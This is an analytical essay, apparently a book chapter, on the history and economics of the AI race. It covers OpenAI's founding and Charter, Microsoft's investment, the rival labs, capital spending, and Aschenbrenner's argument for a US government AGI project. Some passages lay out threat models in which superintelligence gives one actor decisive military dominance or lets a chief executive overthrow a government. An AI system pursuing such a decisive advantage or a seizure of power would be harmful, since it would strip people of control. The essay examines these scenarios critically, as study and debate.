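Musk had helped found OpenAI because he did not want Google or Hassabis to be first. Two years later, his colleagues Sutskever and Brockman did not trust him to be first, and they had doubts about Altman. The argument for stopping a dictator gives no way to tell who could safely win, so people who accept it have a reason to distrust whoever is ahead, including their friends.

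Musk soon lost confidence in OpenAI's chances. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue might one day pay for enough computing power, and Musk agreed that nothing else had even a chance of rivaling Google. According to OpenAI's account in a court filing (OpenAI, 2025), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk control or let Tesla absorb OpenAI, so he quit. That December he wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was zero without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

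Altman set out to raise the billions of dollars OpenAI needed. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft then invested. It wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research at the time, according to an Associated Press report on the 2026 trial published by WTOP. Microsoft, which feared falling behind Google, was now helping to pay for computers at a lab whose founders feared what Google might do with AGI.

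### The promise to stop competing

In his reply to Musk in January 2018, Brockman wrote that it did not matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI turned this into a promise in its Charter that April. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

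The promise addresses Bostrom's worry that competitors will take risks to get ahead, because two laboratories have no reason to take such risks once one has joined the other.

But OpenAI decides whether the conditions for helping another project are met, and it could use any of them as a reason to refuse. It has to judge that the other project shares its values, though its founders started the lab because they distrusted their most likely rival. It also has to accept that the other project will build AGI first, which is hard to establish when several companies keep overtaking one another. Judging whether a project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years requires a forecast, and experts' forecasts for AGI differ by decades. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which makes it less likely that another project will be far enough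 ahead to qualify for its help.

Microsoft's investment made this clause harder to carry out. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". In the passages that thezvi quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this. Amodei's figure may be too high, because the Charter refers to assisting another project, which OpenAI could do without merging. But OpenAI had said in March that it would merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing, and by the summer Microsoft could block that merger.

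OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors approached Amodei, by then chief executive of the rival Anthropic, about merging the two companies and replacing Altman. The idea did not get far. It was part of a search for a new chief executive, and Palazzolo does not suggest that the directors thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

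In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz regarded this as arguably the moment when OpenAI, under its Charter, might stop competing and start working with others. OpenAI kept competing. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company's new principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. They do foresee working with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The old Charter was still on the company's website that August, but according to Tech Brew, insiders say it no longer guides OpenAI's behaviour.

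The directors of the nonprofit that formally controls OpenAI would be best placed to invoke the clause. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, counts eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the for-profit. Those nine would have to tell their own investors that OpenAI was giving up the race. Altman and Brockman have meanwhile become more comfortable with rivalry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 2026, they write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The Charter had treated competition in the last stage before AGI as a danger. If competition instead protects against concentrated power, OpenAI has a reason to keep going no matter who is ahead.

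### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

People who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders founded three more labs. Amodei left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues, and Anthropic began work in 2021. He distrusted Altman, and wrote that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", a line thezvi quotes from the *New Yorker* investigation. He also described in his notes a meeting where Altman accused the two Amodeis of plotting a coup. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

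Someone could make these complaints about a chief executive's honesty and broken safety promises without fearing that he would rule the world. Amodei also gave a more ordinary reason for leaving in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out your own with people you trust. Neither reason required him to enter the race, since he could have studied safety at a university. Anthropic's founders chose to train large models because they thought much of the important safety research was possible only on the most capable systems. If OpenAI had upheld its promise to assist other projects, Anthropic would now be an obvious candidate for its help, and Amodei would have had one less reason to leave.

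Musk's motives for starting xAI in 2023 were more mixed. That April he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would create a third option, alongside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. His private messages from those months are mostly about money. In October 2022 he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation disturbed him and was a "bait and switch", because he had provided almost all of its early funding. In a May 2023 email about Twitter's finances, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that xAI should pay for some new GPUs and that Twitter would "benefit greatly" because it needed machine learning for recommendations and search. His fear of a single winner was probably sincere, because he had been expressing it in private and in public since at least 2015. But by 2023 he also had a grievance against OpenAI, and he owned Twitter,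 which could use what xAI built.

Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024, came closest to repeating the reasoning of 2015. According to Farrow and Marantz, his doubts about Altman increased as he grew convinced that OpenAI was nearing AGI. In the autumn of 2023 he told another director that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". He believed that people who end up in such positions are often interested in power. He and colleagues gathered some seventy pages of messages and personnel documents for the board, and one of his memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, beginning with "Lying". Sutskever behaved as though he believed that a leader's character matters more as AGI approaches, which follows if the dominance warning is true.

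He lost his board seat when Altman returned. The new company's launch statement did not mention Altman or dictatorship. The founders said they would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which is roughly what the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had intended.

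OpenAI treated Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence as rivals. When it raised $6.6 billion, it asked the investors not to back any of the three, two people with direct knowledge of the request told The Information. In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman tried to explain why there was so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him blaming "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", which he likened to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. The 2017 emails support his explanation. It also suits him, since the *New Yorker* had published his colleagues' complaints only days before, and saying that the desire to control AGI makes everyone behave badly draws attention away from his own conduct.

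### What Google would have done without OpenAI

Without OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence would probably not exist, at least not in their present form. Whether advanced AI would have arrived much later depends largely on what Google would have done. Its researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public.

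The best case for a large effect is that OpenAI was willing to build much larger models when others were not. In 2019 it built GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A year later it built GPT-3, with 175 billion. Between the two, its researchers published measurements showing how predictably such models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Google had the chips to do this first but did not. The money might not have come from elsewhere either. WTOP reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Some of OpenAI's early money came from people worried about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave it $30 million in 2017, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

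OpenAI's published work also helped its rivals directly. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to do parkour. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public for nearly three years, but it announced a public one less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One could reasonably conclude from all this that OpenAI brought the race forward by several years.

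The best case for a small effect is that OpenAI was only months ahead. Arguing for buying GPUs in 2017, Sutskever wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. Given enough of it, he thought, researchers would find the right algorithms. If so, other people would have found them too, because chips were improving whatever OpenAI did. Many of OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have been at Google or Facebook, which had far more GPUs. By April 2022 Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT.

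Character.AI is good evidence that the public would soon have been talking to fluent chatbots even without OpenAI, though its product caused far less alarm at Google than ChatGPT did. PaLM is weaker evidence, because Google trained it after GPT-3 and may have been responding to that model. OpenAI therefore probably sped up the building of very large language models more than it sped up public access to them. Without OpenAI, a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than no delay or a decade, but nobody can test this estimate.

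Even that year or two was not entirely due to fear of a single winner. The fear brought in Musk's money, and it was one reason the founders kept trying to match Google. But they decided to build larger models because their experiments kept working, and some of them would have wanted to do this research anyway. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it still planned to focus on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money in the long term only after creating safe AGI. The founders' published emails, which are sparse after 2019, contain nothing linking the release of ChatGPT to fear of anyone's dictatorship.

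## Commercial competition or a dominance prize: what drove the race after ChatGPT

About a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release in November 2022. Google earned more than half its revenue from search advertising, and people were now asking their questions to a chatbot that carried no Google ads. Companies that had shown little fear of a single winner now had a commercial reason to hurry, and they had far more money than OpenAI's early donors. The founders of the leading labs had worried for years about what a rival might do with AGI, but that worry may have contributed little to the much larger race that followed.

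### What each motive predicts

Companies that compete for customers can be expected to release products quickly, because an unreleased model earns nothing, and to cut prices when customers can easily switch. Their spending should follow the revenue they expect, even if it is some years away. They should also be able to tolerate a rival's success. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, have shared the cloud computing market for more than a decade, and all three make money from it.

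A company seeking the dominance prize would use its money and chips differently from one competing for customers. In Bostrom's argument, the decisive lead comes from AI that improves AI, so the company would put scarce chips into automating its own research before serving customers. It would spend more than it could plausibly recoup from sales and keep its strongest model for its own researchers, where rivals could not study it. It would also refuse to let a rival lead, even in a market with room for both.

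Many of these signs would also appear if a company expected one firm to win almost the whole market, the way Microsoft once won the market for personal computer operating systems. A company that fears ending up with no customers can justify years of losses even if nobody there is thinking about world domination. The most informative decisions are therefore those where the two motives would lead to opposite choices, such as whether to rent computers to a rival.

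### Google's "code red"

Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved several teams onto AI products. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself. Chatbots threatened Google's advertising business because a direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a list of links. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its promotional material contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Microsoft had just put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

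In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind, the two AI laboratories that Google had run side by side since 2014, and put Hassabis in charge. Pooling staff and chips makes sense under either motive, but the timing fits a commercial motive better. Google's leaders had known for nine years that DeepMind was trying to build AGI, but they merged the laboratories only after a competitor had threatened Google's search business.

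The threat to Google's search business was real. Annual growth in Google's revenue from search and related advertising fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). People who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link in just 8 per cent of visits.

### Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. On 12 June that year, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave his reasons for investing in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He called that a mistake, because the laboratories had used the same infrastructure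 to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

Scott's example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Even with the template for it, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version. Google had already put similar models into its products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and he was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, telling her it explained why he wanted the deal.

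Scott worried about losing to Google in search, email and computing infrastructure. He does not mention superintelligence in the published text, though long passages are redacted. He did write that the scale of the laboratories' ambition was driving everything from chip design to programming tools. At DeepMind and OpenAI, some of that ambition came from wanting to build AGI before the wrong people did. Believers in the dominance prize may therefore have set a pace that Microsoft had to match for ordinary business reasons.

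Scott and Hood made a similar case when they asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion that month. According to GeekWire's coverage of his testimony at the 2026 trial, Scott warned that building Microsoft's own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a demanding customer for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, because serving one would show the company what infrastructure to build.

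By early 2023 Microsoft was planning for a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment of roughly $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A dollar target suggests a commercial motive rather than a pursuit of world dominance. The Next Web's headline, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*, also describes a commercial concern. IBM once dominated computing, then lost control of the personal computer to its own suppliers, including Microsoft.

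Microsoft's costs have since grown far beyond $13 billion, but the returns could still satisfy an investor interested only in money. Its head of corporate development, Michael Wetter, testified that spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. The Information counted more than $30 billion in revenue for 2023 to 2025 by including server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft also holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth some $230 billion on paper at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure.

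### Falling prices

Developers pay to use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it text. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens, or fragments of words, sent to the model and $60 per million it generated. GPT-5, a much better model, cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. That November, Anthropic cut the price of its top line of models by two-thirds, from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25.

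Competition for customers should push prices down like this, especially when a developer can change supplier by rewriting a few lines of code. The list prices exaggerate the fall, though, because newer models use many more tokens to work through a problem. Some of the fall also came from cheaper computing, which would have let even a monopolist charge less. A company bent on dominance might also sell cheaply, to deny its rivals revenue. But chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time, so a lab that is short of chips and cares only about reaching superintelligence has little reason to attract more customers than it needs to pay its bills.

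### Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can compare its promises with its income. Its third-quarter figures are unaudited. Revenue was $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, while spending on computing and infrastructure grew almost fivefold to $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short contracts at high prices. It told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute".

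Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, with half due by the end of 2030. The timing of the payments is consistent with a company that cares about revenue. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public.

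After that first year, the commitments average around $116 billion a year to the end of 2030. Anthropic would need to increase its revenue by about 70 per cent to cover them, and by more to pay for anything else. Revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It had more than doubled in the previous quarter, and Nolan (2026) highlights the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The commitments are a large risk, but a lender could follow the reasoning behind them.

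OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion. That looked much more like spending without regard to revenue, although Altman defended it by forecasting hundreds of billions of dollars in sales by 2030. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If the report is right, the average yearly commitment is about two and a half times OpenAI's revenue, down from almost nine times in November 2025.

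Judgements about what is "beyond foreseeable revenue" have therefore gone out of date quickly. Karan Girotra, a professor of operations at Cornell Tech, told the Associated Press that investment in AI used to be speculative but is now "traditional investment in something we know works", as WTOP reports. That may be too confident for contracts running into the 2030s, but many of the lenders see it that way.

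### The large technology companies' spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it for AI, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had planned about $640 billion. They spent a little over $400 billion in 2025 and, as Fitzgerald's figures imply, roughly $250 billion in 2024.

The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for the year with quarterly figures from Business Standard and from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a report in the *Financial Times*. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending.

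| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the same quarter. They are now borrowing and selling shares to keep building. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

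Shareholders reacted badly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results, more than half of it at Alphabet. The companies kept their plans almost unchanged, and Microsoft made a small cut because suppliers delivered late. They had customers waiting, though managers who defy their shareholders may be pursuing something other than profit. Over the year, revenue rose 48 per cent at Azure, 39 per cent at Amazon's cloud business and 103 per cent at Google's, and Google could not meet the demand for its data centres.

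They also risked losing existing business if they stopped. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes how AI is hurting the older businesses that fund it. Other companies' chatbots would hurt Google's search advertising if Google had none of its own. Pichai told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and a chief executive worried only about his search business could say that in good faith.

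Spending by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI lab, is harder to explain this way. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans capital spending of $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly on data centres in Tennessee. The 2027 figure is larger than Amazon's for 2026, and SpaceX has no cloud business of Amazon's size that could use the capacity if its own models don't sell.

### Automated researchers and restricted models

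In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI two targets: an AI system able to do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first, by its own measurements. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code that month. A company seeking a decisive strategic advantage would choose these goals, because an automated researcher would bring about Bostrom's crossover, the point at which AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

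There are also commercial reasons to automate research. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce and very expensive, and a system that can do their work could also do the work of many customers' employees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic gave to investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic also claims that its business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. On this reading, Anthropic told investors that it needs, to stay in business, the same intelligence explosion that lets one project overpower all the others in Bostrom's book.

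Anthropic admitted in the same document that using AI to speed up its research might make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports. A company worried only about sales might accept that risk too, so the admission is weak evidence of motive. But it means that a purely commercial race can produce the hazard Bostrom attributed to a race for dominance.

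How a lab divides its chips would be better evidence of what drives it than the targets it sets. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers. That split fits the prediction that a lab seeking dominance would put research first, but it also fits a young company developing its next product, as a drug company spends heavily on research before it has much to sell. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the research share went into automating research. If Anthropic were turning away profitable customers to free up chips for automated researchers, that would be hard to explain by profits over the next few years.

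The labs have held back some of their strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in September 2026, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full capabilities for cyberattack and defence. But OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get a version within days that refuses advanced cyber requests. A company hoping to use a secret lead against everyone else would not advertise the model and then sell access to most of its capabilities. OpenAI's stated reason for the restriction, that criminals could misuse the model, is a better explanation. Even so, OpenAI's staff have such models before customers do, and any company that tests a model before release gains that advantage whether it seeks it or not.

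### How each motive feeds the other

The prospect of AI that changes the world helps a company raise money, whether or not its leaders believe in it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic then sold them $81 billion of shares. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The same prospect also attracts staff, as OpenAI's founders knew when they wrote their first announcement.

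Anyone who wants dominance needs customers to pay for it. Anthropic's annual computing commitments equal its current annual revenue, so even someone with no interest in profit would need to sell Claude to reach superintelligence.

What executives say to investors is weak evidence for the same reason. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal company. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei said he wanted to improve the whole industry whether or not Anthropic was ahead. If he means it, he would accept second place, which someone pursuing the dominance prize would not. He also promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to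 compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will slow the frontier only together with the rest of the industry. A company would set that condition whether it feared losing customers or losing the prize. Amodei and his six co-founders also own shares worth nearly $150 billion between them, which would explain why they want Anthropic to do well even if they had no interest in dominance.

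The founders' control of Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to any profits. The share is therefore useful only for control. Anthropic presents its unusual structure as a way to balance profit with the benefit of humanity, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. But Mark Zuckerberg also kept a majority of the votes when Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012 as a company that sold advertisements.

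### Decisions that fit only one motive

The companies' dealings with one another are the best evidence that commercial competition is enough to explain the race. Musk started his lab, now called SpaceXAI, because he did not trust Google or OpenAI to lead. But in 2026 it agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, another rival, for up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). When Anthropic went public, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

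These deals would be reckless if the sellers thought the winner would rule the losers. A company that believes in that prize should hoard chips, and in 2017 Sutskever wanted an exclusive supply of them for that sort of reason. The investments in Anthropic would pay off as a hedge only if courts still enforced shareholders' rights against a company that dominated the world. Musk's decision is easier to defend, because he may be using the rent to pay for a later attempt of his own. At $37 billion a year, the rent would cover about an eighth of what SpaceX plans to spend in 2027. But he would still be strengthening a leading competitor in the years he presumably considers decisive.

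Commercial competition explains OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft less well. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", and a clause could later have cut Microsoft off from new models if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. A supplier interested only in sales would not offend its biggest customer by withholding its best future product, so OpenAI's leaders must have thought that AGI was fundamentally different from an ordinary product. Microsoft's acceptance suggests a commercial motive, because a company investing to win dominance would be unlikely to agree to such terms unless it considered AGI too remote to argue about. The two companies dropped the clause in 2026, in a renegotiation that also let OpenAI sell through other companies' clouds. By then OpenAI expected an automated researcher within two years, yet it gave up the power to keep AGI from Microsoft.

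The other evidence that a dominance prize drove the race is a remark attributed to Larry Page, who is still one of Google's controlling shareholders. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had "evidently" told colleagues many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. No commercial plan can justify that preference. But Baker was repeating what he had heard, and Google is nowhere near bankruptcy despite its spending.

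The motive probably differs from company to company. Fear of losing business in search, cloud computing and office software is enough to explain what Google and Microsoft did after ChatGPT, and demand for cloud computing explains most of Amazon's spending. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who believed in the dominance prize, or feared that others would win it, chose to aim for AGI and to automate research, and commercial funding then let them do it on a scale that no donor could have paid for. The timing also counts against the warnings as the main cause of the spending, which reached hundreds of billions only after there was a product that people would pay for. *Superintelligence* had been on sale for more than eight years when ChatGPT came out, and in that time the largest known sums that big companies had paid to enter the race for AGI were Google's $650 million for DeepMind and Microsoft's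 first investments in OpenAI.

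## The case AI insiders made for a national AGI project, and what governments adopted

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online, that the United States government would take charge of the AI race. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. Brockman had put a "Government project" on OpenAI's schedule in 2017, but in a private email and without a date. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if his forecasts came true.

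### From AGI to a decisive lead

The argument starts with a forecast in *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) those of a smart high-school student, and Aschenbrenner expected another jump of that size by 2027. He called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter (2024) replied on Lawfare, a website about national security law, that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

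AGI would then speed up AI research. In the series' second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, or 100,000-fold over a decade. A leading laboratory can keep up this pace with a few hundred top researchers. By 2027, he thinks, there will be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. Because these AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers have, he claims only a tenfold speedup rather than a millionfold one. A decade of progress would then take a year.

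Even a tenfold increase requires the automated researchers to get ten times as much out of each chip. Aschenbrenner thinks they could, because they would choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would by itself cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner considered perhaps the most compelling objection. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading laboratories' progress, so extra researchers may achieve less than Aschenbrenner assumes. This part of his argument is the same as Bostrom's crossover, with added estimates of researchers and chips.

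Aschenbrenner relies on his comparison with the Gulf War to argue that fast research would lead to military dominance. In *Situational Awareness*, he claims that a lead of a couple of years would probably defeat even nuclear deterrence. The leader could find its rival's submarines with better sensors, sabotage its missiles with swarms of tiny drones, and shoot down whatever the rival still launched. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

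The Gulf War supports a weaker claim than this. The American-led coalition fought with weapons its members had spent decades designing, building and practising with, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country with superintelligence would still have to turn designs into working factories and hidden drones before its rival noticed. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown obstacles could slow this, and relies on robots building more robots to overcome them.

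### Why he wanted the government in charge

China could erase an American lead by stealing a copy of a finished AI model, which is a large file of numbers. Google DeepMind published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states. According to the essay on security in *Situational Awareness*, DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal an AGI even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting the odds down to single digits would take something like a government project. Governments can vet employees intensively, imprison people who leak secrets, and guard data centres as they guard military bases.

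Aschenbrenner also feared the companies' own leaders. In *IV. The Project*, he writes that a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the United States government, without needing help from employees because AI would have replaced most of them. Sutskever and Brockman had a similar fear about Musk in 2017. Aschenbrenner would rather trust the institutions that already restrain the American military, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also warns that in China, robot soldiers would obey a dictator perfectly and so end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. Robot soldiers would obey an American president just as perfectly, so he is relying on a restraint that he expects superintelligence to remove in China.

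He also argues that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that it still controlled its systems, but with a two-month lead, he thinks it would almost certainly not pause. He calls the hope of a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and not interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on its own AI.

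Aschenbrenner suggests that the Project might work like a defence contract, with cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government forming a joint venture. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle the dangers competently, but he expects start-ups to do worse. He says he is mainly predicting the project, not recommending it. However, he adds that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better", which amounts to a recommendation for any official who believes him.

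### How much depends on the dominance prize

If a two-year lead brought better weapons but not the power to disarm a rival, the forecasts about AGI and automated research would not change, since they concern what machines can do. Companies would still need better security, because terrorists and criminals could misuse a stolen model. But the government would have much less reason to take over AGI development. The case against a treaty would also be far weaker, because a country could not gain permanent control by cheating. And if both sides could slow down without much risk, neither would need a two-year lead to make time for safety.

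Belief in a decisive advantage also makes it hard for the leading country to pause. A president who is two years ahead and pauses for six months gives up a quarter of the lead, relying on intelligence agencies that may be wrong about how far behind China is. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, few presidents would take that chance. Aschenbrenner imagines a version of this dilemma in which safety tests look ambiguous, someone proposes a three-month delay, and then a report arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. His only answer is that such decisions need a serious chain of command.

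The essays could also help create the rival they warn about. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party probably hadn't yet grasped what AGI would mean, which he called a saving grace, but he explained what it would mean in detail on a public website. He expected rising revenues and better models to alert Beijing anyway. Even so, an American crash programme with a trillion-dollar computing cluster might alert it sooner, and would leave little doubt about what Washington hoped to gain.

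### Amodei's coalition of democracies

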